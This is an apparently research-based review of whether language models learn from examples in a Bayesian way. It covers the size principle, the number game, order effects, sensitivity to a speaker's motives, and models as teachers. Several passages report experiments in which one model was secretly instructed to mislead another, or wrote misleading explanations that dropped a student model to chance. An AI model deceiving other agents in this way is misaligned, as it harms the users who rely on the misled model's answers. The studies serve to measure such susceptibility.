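| 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 | Departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models reported |

Falck and colleagues also looked at how quickly uncertainty shrinks as the number of coin tosses grows. It shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and closer to that rate in Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

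The departures over long sequences are somewhat ambiguous because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step would make at least one in 22 per cent of 25-item sequences, but in 63 per cent of 100-item sequences. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem, so they rely mostly on short sequences and discard outliers. Accumulated errors explain the clear failures with only 50 invented numbers less convincingly.

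Later work has softened the conclusion without overturning it. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a skewed estimate of how a coin will land, but given enough flips, they broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error comes from the initial estimate. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

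*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model can still come close to it on average. For instance, if a model gives heads a probability of 0.45 when the correct figure is 0.50, the error averages only about 0.007 bits of information per toss, or less than one bit over 100 tosses. How Bayesian a model looks therefore depends on whether the test requires exact agreement or only a small total error.

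In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that coin tosses and random numbers are artificial. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers the model had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. Their test also measures how a model reacts to its own answers, and it may react differently to demonstrations.

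The most favourable results come from models that reason in writing before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on two tasks for which the correct probabilities could be calculated: a guessing game about animals and identifying proteins in invented worlds. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also came close on problems with no exact solution.

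But a model's ability to apply Bayes' rule doesn't show how it assumes examples were sampled. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, the model itself chooses which question to ask or which experiment to run. The correct update uses the probability of the result given the experiment, $p(y \mid \theta, \xi)$, where $\xi$ is the experiment. This is again a label term with no input term. A model could pass the test perfectly and still infer nothing from someone else's choice of examples. A model may also work differently when it solves a stated problem in writing than when it continues a pattern.

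### When should order matter?

Order effects are a serious problem for the view that a model treats examples as independent draws. Under both weak and strong sampling, the likelihood is a product with one factor per example, so the order of the examples doesn't change it. If swapping two examples changes a model's answer, the model is not following either assumption exactly.

But a learner who expects a planned sequence should care about order. Teachers often begin with a simple case and leave the exceptions for later. Take the numbers 2, 4 and 16, and suppose that a teacher of "powers of two" lists them in rising order half of the time and shuffles them otherwise, while a teacher of "even numbers" always shuffles. Three numbers have six possible orders, so the rising order has a probability of

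$$\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac16 = \frac{7}{12}$$

under "powers of two" and 1/6 under "even numbers". It favours the narrow concept by 3.5 to 1. Any other order has a probability of 1/12 under "powers of two", and so favours "even numbers" by 2 to 1.

The size principle alone favours "powers of two" by about 364 to 1. If the learner also considers the order of the examples, the odds become about 1,276 to 1 for the sequence 2, 4, 16, but only 182 to 1 for 2, 16, 4. Because its odds depend on the order, this learner fails a test of exchangeability even though it follows Bayes' rule. It could also fail the martingale test, because a learner that expects the examples to get harder will predict something different for the tenth example than for the first.

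A learner can also expect the order of examples to matter without assuming that a teacher chose them. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model treats the whole prompt as a single document, so each example affects the probability of the next, and even exact Bayesian inference can be somewhat sensitive to order. When they put four GINC examples in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of the four-layer transformer varied by 10 to 40 per cent. That network had learned the training text less well than the larger ones, however, so part of the variation may be error.

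The order effects measured in language models don't look much like responses to a lesson plan. A good plan should be about equally useful to any capable learner, but Lu and colleagues found that an order that suited one model often didn't suit the next. Models also tend to favour the last label in the prompt, which is hard to explain as an expectation about teaching. Wang and colleagues found that order made little difference for the demonstrations they had selected, except on one dataset about emotions. They suspect that models get the information about the task from the content of the examples, and that the effects of order mostly reflect the quirks of each model.

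## Do models draw narrower conclusions when the examples look too coincidental?

A model that treats examples as draws from a concept should lean further towards a narrow rule as more examples fit it. Order effects make it unlikely that any model follows the size principle exactly, but a model could follow it roughly. Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for this narrowing in the number game (the task in which a computer program printed 2, 16 and 4) and in a version with cities.

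### Numbers and cities

The human answers came from an earlier study by Bigelow and Piantadosi, in which 606 people saw sets of one to four numbers. About 12 people judged each further number, and Padmanabhan and colleagues took the majority answer. They compared these answers with 33 rules, such as "even", "prime", "ends in 3" and "power of 2". They used only the 146 sets that fit at least two of these rules, because with fewer there is no narrower rule to prefer.

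The city game used 500 prominent cities and 18 categories, ranging from "northern hemisphere" (449 cities) to "Oceania" (12). Padmanabhan and colleagues wrote 50 lists of four cities and also used the first one, two and three cities of each list. The same filtering left 181 sets. They collected no human answers for this game.

They tested five models with three prompts. The plain prompt contains a description of the program, a list of values it has produced and a question about whether it will also produce a particular new value. The chain-of-thought prompt adds worked examples whose answers give a rule and then apply it. The "Knowledge" prompt lists the attributes of every example and of the new item, followed by the same question.

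To measure how well a model's answers match a rule, they used the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's yes answers that fit the rule, and $R$ is the share of the rule's members that got a yes. Ten numbers up to 100 end in 3, so a model that answers yes to all 50 odd numbers has an $R$ of 1, a $P$ of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33 for "ends in 3". Padmanabhan and colleagues report the F1 for the narrowest rule that fits the examples, and how often that rule matches the model's answers better than any other rule that fits the examples. They expected both figures to rise as the number of examples grows if the learner is sensitive to suspicious coincidences.

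### What the models did

The numbers in the set 93, 43, 83, 53 are all odd, and they all end in 3. Strong sampling favours "ends in 3" over "odd" by $(50/10)^4$, or 625 to 1. People strongly favoured the narrow rule, and so did a Bayesian learner that uses the size principle. GPT-4o did not favour it with the plain prompt.

The Knowledge prompt for this set includes the facts that 93 is odd, ends in 3 and is divisible by 3, and describes the other numbers in the same way. If the question is about 15, the prompt also includes the facts that 15 is odd and ends in 5. With this prompt, GPT-4o strongly favoured "ends in 3". Padmanabhan and colleagues show results for this set only with the plain and Knowledge prompts, but across all the number sets, GPT-4o's results with the chain-of-thought prompt followed a similar trend to those with the Knowledge prompt.

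The other models were less consistent. With the plain prompt, most scored no better than answering at random or always answering yes. More examples mostly didn't help, though GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four. With the Knowledge prompt, GPT-4o came close to people on numbers. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became clearly more sensitive on cities but less so on numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

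The models differed in how often they answered yes in the number game. People answered yes to 24 per cent of the questions, and the Bayesian learner to 12 per cent.

| Model | Plain | Chain of thought | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

Three of the five models answered yes to the plain prompt less than half the time, and GPT-3.5 almost never did, although Padmanabhan and colleagues write that models mostly answered yes and cite Llama-3-8B. So the failures with the plain prompt don't have a single cause, such as a habit of agreeing. The Knowledge prompt made Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B more likely to say yes, which is the opposite of narrowing.

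### Do models lack access to the right rules?

The models' knowledge of numbers and cities did not account for how sensitive they were to coincidences. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this knowledge by asking the models directly about the attributes of each, since a model can't favour "ends in 3" if it doesn't know which numbers end in 3. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.98 on numbers, while Mistral-7B had only 0.38. GPT-4o knew nearly all the attributes but made little use of them with the plain prompt.

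Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore suggest that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't consider the rules until a prompt brings them up. This is plausible, since the size principle can only favour rules that a learner considers.

However, the Knowledge prompt could also produce narrow answers without the size principle. Suppose a learner answers yes only if the new number has every attribute that the examples share. For 93, 43, 83 and 53, the shared attributes are "odd" and "ends in 3", so this learner accepts 13 and rejects 15 without assuming anything about how the examples were selected.

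The matching learner's score even rises as examples accumulate. The number 93 fits three of the 33 rules: "odd", "divisible by 3" and "ends in 3". If 93 is the only example, the learner accepts only 3, 33, 63 and 93, which have all three attributes, so its F1 for "ends in 3" is 0.57. Adding 43 removes "divisible by 3" from the shared attributes, so the learner accepts all ten numbers that end in 3 and its F1 rises to 1.

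The next table gives the F1 for "ends in 3" for this learner and three others. The two Bayesian learners start with equal belief in all the rules and answer yes when the probability is at least one half, as the study's Bayesian learner does.

| Learner | 93 | 93, 43 | 93, 43, 83, 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, strong sampling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, weak sampling | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
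| Matches all shared attributes | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepts only the examples themselves | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

For this set, scores rise only for the two learners that make no sampling assumption. The learner that follows the size principle already favours "ends in 3" after one number, so its yes-or-no answers cannot become narrower. A rising F1 is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the size principle.

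A model that accepts little beyond the examples will also seem to prefer the narrowest rule, because four examples make up a larger share of a rule that covers ten numbers than of one that covers fifty. With the Knowledge prompt, GPT-3.5 answered yes to only 7 per cent of the numbers, which may be why it strongly favoured the narrowest rule over the others while its F1 for that rule improved much less.

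GPT-4o's answers are harder to explain by strict matching. A number that has every attribute the examples share satisfies every rule that fits them, so the Bayesian learner accepts it too. A strict matcher would say yes at most as often as the Bayesian learner, which did so 12 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o said yes 25 per cent of the time with the Knowledge prompt. It might still have matched more loosely, for instance by accepting numbers with most of the shared attributes. With the chain-of-thought prompt it said yes 11 per cent of the time, which is compatible with strict matching.

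Better-chosen questions could separate these explanations. Suppose a model sees 43 and 83, which are both odd, both prime and both end in 3. Would the program also print 33? A strict matcher rejects 33 because it isn't prime. Under strong sampling, with the three rules equally likely at first, the probability that 33 belongs is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{10^2} + \frac{1}{50^2}}{\frac{1}{10^2} + \frac{1}{25^2} + \frac{1}{50^2}} \approx 0.87,$$

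because "ends in 3" is much smaller than "prime", which has 25 members. Weak sampling also accepts 33, with a probability of 2/3, so a question about 15 is needed as well. Its probability is 1/3 under weak sampling and about 0.03 under strong sampling.

Another option is to measure probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and add examples that don't change which attributes all the examples share. Going from 93 and 43 to all four numbers doesn't change a matcher's predictions, but under strong sampling it lowers the probability of 15 from about 4 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

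A further problem is that the city version of the chain-of-thought prompt shows the model that it should choose the narrower rule. One of its worked examples lists Beijing, Riyadh, Karachi and Phnom Penh, and rejects Madrid because the program seems to be producing Asian cities, even though all five cities are in the northern hemisphere. A model that then chooses the narrower rule may just be following this example. The worked examples for numbers don't have this problem, because each fits only one of the 33 rules.

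### Tests of reasoning models

More recent studies have run the number game on models that reason before answering. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) asked OpenAI's o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 for all 255 of the original sets, ten times each. They compared its answers and people's answers with those of several Bayesian learners, measuring the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1.

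One of these learners gives the same likelihood to every rule that fits the examples, as weak sampling does. It matched people quite well. Its mismatch was 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the standard learner with the size principle and 0.30 for a version of the standard learner fitted to the data. But it was the worst match for o1-mini, with a mismatch of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the standard learner and 0.49 for the fitted one.

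This may be because o1-mini ignores prior probabilities and picks the rule with the highest likelihood, rather than because it relies on the size principle more than people do. When people saw only the number 10, they also accepted some nearby numbers and some numbers related by a rule, but given a single example, o1-mini accepted little else. Its best match, at 0.42, was a learner that always picks rules this way. Bazigaran and Sohn count every range of numbers as a possible rule, including ranges that contain just one number, so this learner concludes from a single 10 that the concept contains only 10.

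This behaviour could be an extreme form of the size principle, or o1-mini might be repeating what it has seen. It moved to broader rules when given more examples, whereas someone who notices a suspicious coincidence starts with a broad rule and then narrows it.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models, including newer ones, on 258 experiments from cognitive science. The paper singles out one trial of the number game because models and people disagreed so strongly on it. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes every time, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

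The size principle doesn't clearly favour either answer here. There are 25 whole numbers from 15 to 39, so strong sampling favours that range over the odd numbers by $2^3$, or 8 to 1. But a range with exactly those limits may have a much lower prior probability than "odd". Wu and colleagues think that people weigh both rules and similarity, while the models use the first compact rule that fits. A single trial, chosen because people and models disagreed on it, can't show how these models respond as examples accumulate.

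A preference for short rules is also different from a preference for narrow ones. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) reports that several models learned number concepts better when the concepts had shorter descriptions in a simple logical language. "Even" has a shorter description than "even and above 50" but covers twice as many numbers, so a preference for short rules would favour the broader one.

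*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) uses a scoring method that can favour broader answers. A model scores higher for explaining several facts with a single claim about rodents than with separate claims about rats and squirrels. The updated tests include GPT-5.4, but they don't measure whether a model favours a smaller concept when several fit equally well.

None of these studies repeats Padmanabhan and colleagues' prompt comparison with reasoning models from 2025 or 2026. These models often work through possible rules without being asked, so they might do better with the plain prompt than GPT-4o did.

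### When an extra fact should weaken a conclusion

Researchers can also look for a sampling assumption by testing for premise non-monotonicity, in which adding a fact to an argument weakens its conclusion. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared 110 people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first experiment, people and models read pairs of arguments about an unnamed property and chose the stronger argument in each pair. For example, an argument might state that robins have the property and conclude that all birds do. The 792 pairs covered 11 known patterns in human reasoning and three domains: mammals, birds and vehicles.

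GPT-4 showed several of these patterns. Like people, it preferred arguments based on similar or typical animals and arguments with more specific conclusions. These results come from the best of four prompts, which asked the model to write out its reasoning first. GPT-3.5 had no reliable preference in most comparisons and seemed to react to superficial features such as the order of the arguments.

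The main exception to GPT-4's success was non-monotonicity, where an extra example makes a conclusion less convincing. In the general form, the conclusion is about a whole category. For example, learning that rabbits share a property with crows and peacocks should make it less convincing that all birds have it. People showed this effect in all three domains, and GPT-4 showed it for mammals and birds. In the specific form, the conclusion is about a single kind. For example, learning that orangutans share a property with flies should make it less convincing that bees have it. People showed this effect for birds and vehicles, but GPT-4 strongly preferred the argument with the extra example in all three domains ($p < 0.001$), often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

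Padmanabhan and colleagues mention this failure as related evidence and illustrate non-monotonicity with several kinds of bear, much as in the enzyme example. But the extra facts in Han and colleagues' test come from a different category, so they rule out the narrow hypothesis instead of making its fit to the examples look like more than coincidence.

Suppose the property belongs either to insects only or to all animals. Learning that orangutans have it rules out "insects only". Bees have the property either way, so the extra fact can't make them less likely to have it, whether the learner assumes weak or strong sampling.

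Now suppose the alternative to "all insects and nothing else" is that the property is scattered, so that each kind of animal has it with a probability of 1 in 10. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, finding the property in flies favours "insects" by 10 to 1, and the probability that bees have it is about 92 per cent. Finding it in orangutans as well rules out "insects", and the probability for bees drops to 10 per cent. This matches the human pattern, but it doesn't depend on how anyone selected the facts, because weak sampling gives the same result.

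GPT-4's answers may therefore differ from people's because it uses different hypotheses about properties, so the difference doesn't show that it ignores how examples were selected. Adding a second bear is a better test. A second bear fits both "bears" and "all animals", so it can weaken the broader conclusion only if the model treats the choice of that example as evidence.

Han and colleagues also tested whether varied facts are more convincing than similar ones. If lions and tigers share a property, it may be limited to big cats, but if lions and giraffes share it, that suggests it is more widespread. GPT-4 preferred the varied facts when the conclusion was about all mammals or all birds, with a borderline result for vehicles ($p = 0.06$), but it had no reliable preference when the conclusion was about a single kind. People did not reliably prefer varied facts in any of the six comparisons,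 and in two of them they preferred the similar ones. This is also a poor test of sampling assumptions, because a giraffe with the property shows that it isn't limited to big cats, even if the giraffe was picked at random.

A separate line of research uses "non-monotonic reasoning" more broadly, to mean any reasoning in which new information can undo an earlier conclusion (*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). A model could be good at this kind of reasoning and still infer nothing from how examples were selected.

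### New words for pictures

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, so they could in principle do the experiment with one or three Dalmatians almost as people do.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to testing this. They showed five vision-language models a picture of an object with an invented name, then a changed version, and asked whether the name could apply to both. The changes affected features such as shape, texture or number of parts. Models and people broadly agreed on which changes mattered most, but the models extended the names more widely than people did.

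However, each name came with only one picture of the object. Without a comparison between one picture and three, it is unclear whether the models use names more broadly because of a sampling assumption or just because they have a looser idea of similarity.

Studies of image networks make that kind of comparison, but they don't test prompted language models. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) simulated Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment with networks trained on labelled pictures. Vera built simple learners that extend a word to any picture close enough to the examples. Adults extend a word further after varied examples than after narrow ones, and no single cut-off for any of the trained networks reproduced the size of that difference. The best increase was 66.7 percentage points, compared with 76.4 for adults. Similarity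 with a fixed cut-off therefore falls slightly short of explaining how people extend words, but this is little evidence of what a language model would do with three Dalmatians in its prompt.

### The limits of a computer program

Padmanabhan and colleagues describe sensitivity to suspicious coincidences as closely connected to how people interpret speakers. But their prompts describe a computer program that produces values, with no speaker and nobody trying to help. The natural reading is that the program draws its values from those that fit the concept, which is strong sampling. Even a clear narrowing effect in GPT-4o would therefore be evidence only that the model treats examples as drawn from the concept, not that it treats them as deliberately chosen.

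The weak results with the plain prompt are some evidence against strong sampling in the five models, since the story all but states that the values come from the concept. But a model that draws no narrow conclusion from a program's output might still draw one from examples that a person had picked, just as people in the widget experiment gave narrower answers when they read the story about a teacher. Padmanabhan and colleagues told the same story about the source of the values in every prompt, so their results can't show whether a model would treat the two sources differently.

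## Does a model's inference change when it is told why it was given the information?

Padmanabhan and colleagues told every model that a computer program had produced the values. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the explanation. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet either that another player had offered a number as advice or that the model had spied on that player's real answer. Both models gave less weight to the number when it was offered as advice. A model can therefore use what it is told about why it has some information, although the information here was someone's answer to a question, not a set of demonstrations.

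### Advice and stolen answers

The experiment adapts an earlier one on people. Player 1 looks at 20 pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimates how many more blue circles than yellow ones each contains. Player 2 then gets 20 different, harder pictures with the same correct answers. After making a first guess, Player 2 is randomly assigned to see either a number Player 1 left as advice or, by spying, the number Player 1 actually guessed. Player 2 can then revise its guess. According to the instructions, spying always reveals the real guess, but advice does not have to be honest.

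People had only two seconds per picture, which left them unsure enough to want help. A time limit wouldn't have that effect on a model, so Wu and colleagues cluttered the pictures with other shapes instead. GPT-4o's first guesses were right 16 to 18 per cent of the time and Claude's 41 to 43 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for people. The same model played both parts, with 30 runs for each combination of model, payoff and prompt style.

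The measure is how far Player 2 moves towards the other player's number, as a share of the gap between the two players' numbers. People moved 0.34 of the way towards advice and 0.37 towards a spied answer. Both models also moved significantly less towards advice than towards a spied answer. When the models reasoned in writing first, they moved much further than people did, covering more than 0.6 of the gap in three of four cases.

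The payoffs also affected the models, more than they affected people. In the cooperative game, both players earn a dollar if either is right, while in the competitive game only the player with the most correct answers earns anything. Both models and people moved more toward Player 1's guess in the cooperative game. This is a slightly odd strategy, because if Player 1's real guess is right, both players already have their dollar. Player 2 gains nothing by repeating it and would do better to try another plausible number, so the larger shift looks more like trust than a calculation about money.

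The experiment changes the information slightly as well as the story about where it came from. Player 2 sees Player 1's actual guess when spying, but sees whatever number Player 1 chose to send when receiving advice. Any dishonest advice may also have looked less plausible, and Player 2 could have discounted it for that reason alone. The instructions also include a warning that advice may be dishonest, so the models didn't have to think of this themselves.

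More importantly for demonstrations, advice in this design can never be more informative than spying, because the most helpful thing Player 1 can do is pass on its real guess. Suppose that guess is right 60 per cent of the time, advice is honest 70 per cent of the time, and dishonest advice is never right. The advised number is then right $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42$ per cent of the time. Complete honesty would raise this to 60 per cent, the same as spying and the maximum possible. Demonstrations chosen to help can be more informative than the same examples drawn at random, as when a helpful purpose raised the probability of "Dalmatian" from 2/3 to 4/5. Wu and colleagues measured caution about a source, which is different from drawing stronger conclusions from examples chosen to help.

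### Weighing a recommendation

In the second experiment, the speaker always shares information deliberately, but the speaker's motives vary. In one scenario, a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger recommends a credit card and earns nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 for doing so. Other scenarios cover real estate and medicine. The models rated how good each recommended option was likely to be, how much each speaker cared about the listener, and how attractive each payment was.

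Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with a model of rational listening from cognitive science. It assumes that a speaker values an action $a$ by the listener by

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1 - \lambda) R_S(a),$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's, and $\lambda$ measures the speaker's benevolence from 0 to 1. The speaker favours statements that lead to a high joint reward, and the listener reasons back from the statement to what the option is worth. This has the same structure as the model of teaching, except that the speaker may be selfish.

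For example, suppose a card is equally likely to be good, worth 1 to the listener, or bad, worth −1. The speaker earns 1 if the listener takes it, and expects the listener to follow any recommendation. Staying silent is worth 0 to both. Suppose also that the speaker recommends the card with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2R_{\text{joint}}})$. A friend with $\lambda = 0.9$ then recommends a good card 88 per cent of the time and a bad one 17 per cent of the time, so the friend's recommendation raises the probability that the card is good from 50 to 84 per cent. A stranger with $\lambda = 0.1$ also recommends a good card 88 per cent of the time, but recommends a bad one 83 per cent of the time, so the stranger's recommendation raises the probability only to 51 per cent.

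The table gives the average correlations for the larger models. The rational model uses each language model's own ratings of trust and payment.

| Model | With people's ratings | With the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.925 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| o1 | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini | 0.712 | 0.716 |
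| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.643 | 0.326 |

The last three are early reasoning models, and they did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when it received the recommendation directly, but −0.141 when it advised a user who had received one.

The high correlations come from favourable conditions. Each model judged all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which makes it fairly obvious that those two details are supposed to matter.

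Agreement was much weaker in the third experiment, which used 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B, the correlation with the rational model never exceeded 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the language model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 set-ups, but only to 0.31 at best. Agreement was generally better for short transcripts than for long ones.

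An ordinary few-shot prompt is more like the videos than the credit card scenario in that it rarely states who picked the examples or why. A model that responds to a clearly stated motive may still assume nothing about motive when the prompt doesn't state one.

### Knowing about a source without using it

Two studies of newer models suggest that a model can judge a source or its advice correctly and still answer as if it hadn't.

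In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among real websites, picking the best second-hand deal while avoiding a scam, and choosing the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, the models averaged 67 to 74 per cent. Another model, secretly instructed to either help or mislead them, then gave them advice. Helpful advice raised performance by 19.9 points on average, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6.

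The models could usually tell the difference when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the misleading adviser's recommended actions at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54.

Robinson and colleagues also added a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative, and that the model should follow it only if it believed the advice was correct. With the warning, models recovered 18.1 points when the advice was misleading but lost 15.6 points when it was helpful. The warning apparently made them less likely to follow any advice, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. In the coding tasks, they recovered less than one point. There were only 24 tasks in total. The warning also combines information about motive with an instruction, so it is unclear which had the effect.

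Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, came closer to the design that a test of sampling assumptions needs. Two sources disagree about a fact. One was right in seven of its last eight reports, the other in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues kept the current reports the same and swapped the two records. If each source's record is its true accuracy and exactly one of the two is right this time, the better source is favoured by

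$$\frac{\frac78 \cdot \frac12}{\frac18 \cdot \frac12} = 7 \text{ to } 1,$$

so a model that always gives the more probable answer should switch sides whenever the records do.

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
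| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models nearly always identified the better source, but they ranged from using that knowledge fully to not using it at all. GPT-5.4 was sensitive to where information came from, since its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one.

A source can also matter more or less depending on how the prompt presents it. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points.

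These records concern a source's accuracy, not its intentions. The result still matters for experiments that tell a model how its examples were chosen. If the model's answers stay the same when that explanation changes, the model may have understood the explanation but not used it. To check whether it understood, an experimenter should ask it in a separate prompt who picked the examples and why.

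### Models as teachers

To learn as a pedagogical learner does, a model would have to predict, at least roughly, which examples a helpful teacher would choose. Models seem able to do this when they are the ones teaching.

Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, used a task in which a student moves down a network of points, collecting a reward at each. The student knows only some of the connections between points and takes the best path it can find. The teacher sees the whole network and the student's path, then reveals one connection to the student. In an example from the instructions, the student collects a total reward of 4, but one different step near the end would have made it 6. A student who knew about that connection would have used it, so the teacher can infer that this student doesn't know about it.

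An ideal teacher makes this inference for every set of connections $T$ that the student might know, given the path $\zeta$ that the student took. It then reveals the connection $x$ with the highest expected benefit:

$$U(x) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \zeta)\,\big(V_{T \cup \{x\}} - V_T\big)$$

Here $V_T$ is the most that a student who knows $T$ can earn, so the bracket is the improvement from learning $x$.

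Harootonian and colleagues compared the choices of 12 models with those of this ideal teacher and of simpler strategies, such as revealing connections between points with high rewards. The ideal teacher best matched the choices of most models. People were more divided, with some reasoning about the student and others relying on simple strategies. However, a simple strategy often leads to the same choice as the ideal teacher's, so Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut without representing what the student knows.

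Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, studied teaching by example more directly by having GPT-4 choose examples for students with different misconceptions. A student who thinks that $\frac15 \times \frac25$ is $\frac25$, for instance, is probably treating multiplication like addition, and needs different examples from one who adds fractions by adding their denominators. For simulated students, GPT-4's examples worked better than random ones but worse than those chosen by ATOM, a method that estimates the student's misconception and picks the example that should best correct it. For people trying to work out a mystery function, GPT-4 and ATOM did about equally well, and both were significantly better than random selection.

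When the simulated students were learning functions, GPT-4 had to identify which of two misconceptions each student had started with. It was right 64 per cent of the time after 10 examples but only 53 per cent after 40, which is barely better than guessing. Some of its success as a teacher may come from choosing examples that are generally easy to learn from. For instance, it tended to start with small numbers, which probably suited people better than the large ones that ATOM chose first.

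The students' side of the experiment is less relevant because the simulated students do not reason about why a teacher chose an example. The general formula for their beliefs has a term for the label but none for the input. Ross and Andreas acknowledge this difference from real students, who may reason about the teacher's choice.

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had one language model, the teacher, write explanations that another, the student, used as demonstrations on new problems. The teacher could tailor its explanations to a particular student. Deliberately misleading explanations could also reduce the student's performance to random chance, so any assumptions the student made about its teacher were not enough to protect it.

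### Does the ability to teach help a model learn?

None of these experiments tests whether models also work out what a helpful teacher would show when they read someone else's examples.

There is some reason to doubt that telling a model why it was given information changes its inference. In the number game, GPT-4o made little use of the narrower rules until the prompt listed the relevant attributes. A model that doesn't consider a rival concept can't take into account how a teacher would have ruled it out. Harootonian and colleagues asked models to mark three connections that the student probably didn't know before choosing one to reveal. The models marked sensible ones, but their later teaching did not reliably improve, whereas the same exercise had improved people's teaching.

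The undergraduates in Shafto and colleagues' third experiment drew the expected conclusions more reliably if they had played the teacher first. An experimenter could try the same with a model by having it choose examples for several concepts and then, in the same conversation, learn from examples someone else has chosen.

### One strawberry, four stories

No known experiment gives a model the same demonstrations while varying whether it is told that a teacher, a random draw or a retrieval system selected them. Tong and colleagues instead changed the demonstrations and kept the prompt template the same. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that examples chosen for teaching help people most when they know that someone chose the examples for that purpose. It is not known whether the same is true of language models.

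The research on motives suggests that such a test could usefully include a story about someone who wants to mislead. If a prompt mentions that a person picked the examples, a model might draw a narrower conclusion because it assumes the person is helpful, or become cautious because the person might not be helpful. The story would help to separate these two responses.

Suppose again that there are 40 kinds of fruit, 10 of them red, and that "fruit" and "red fruit" are equally likely rules. The prompt contains one example, a strawberry labeled "yes", and a question about a banana. The labels are always correct, and whoever picks the example can show only items that fit the rule. A retrieval system picks the example because it is similar to the question, without regard to the rule, which amounts to weak sampling.

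For a helpful teacher of "fruit", a strawberry would leave a learner who assumes random draws with a belief of 1/5 in the right rule, while any of the 30 other fruits would raise it to 1. With the power $\alpha$ at 1, the chance of showing the strawberry is

$$\frac{\frac15}{10 \cdot \frac15 + 30} = \frac{1}{160}.$$

A teacher of "red fruit" has a 1/10 chance of showing the strawberry, so the strawberry favours "red fruit" by 16 to 1. A power of −1 describes someone who prefers examples that produce less belief in the right rule. That person would have a 1/16 chance of showing the strawberry if the rule is "fruit", so it favours "red fruit" by only 1.6 to 1.

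| Story about the strawberry | Odds for "red fruit" | Probability that the banana gets a yes |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieval system matched it to the question | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Someone picked it to mislead | 1.6 to 1 | 38% |
| Someone drew it at random from items that fit the rule | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| Someone picked it to convey the rule | 16 to 1 | 6% |

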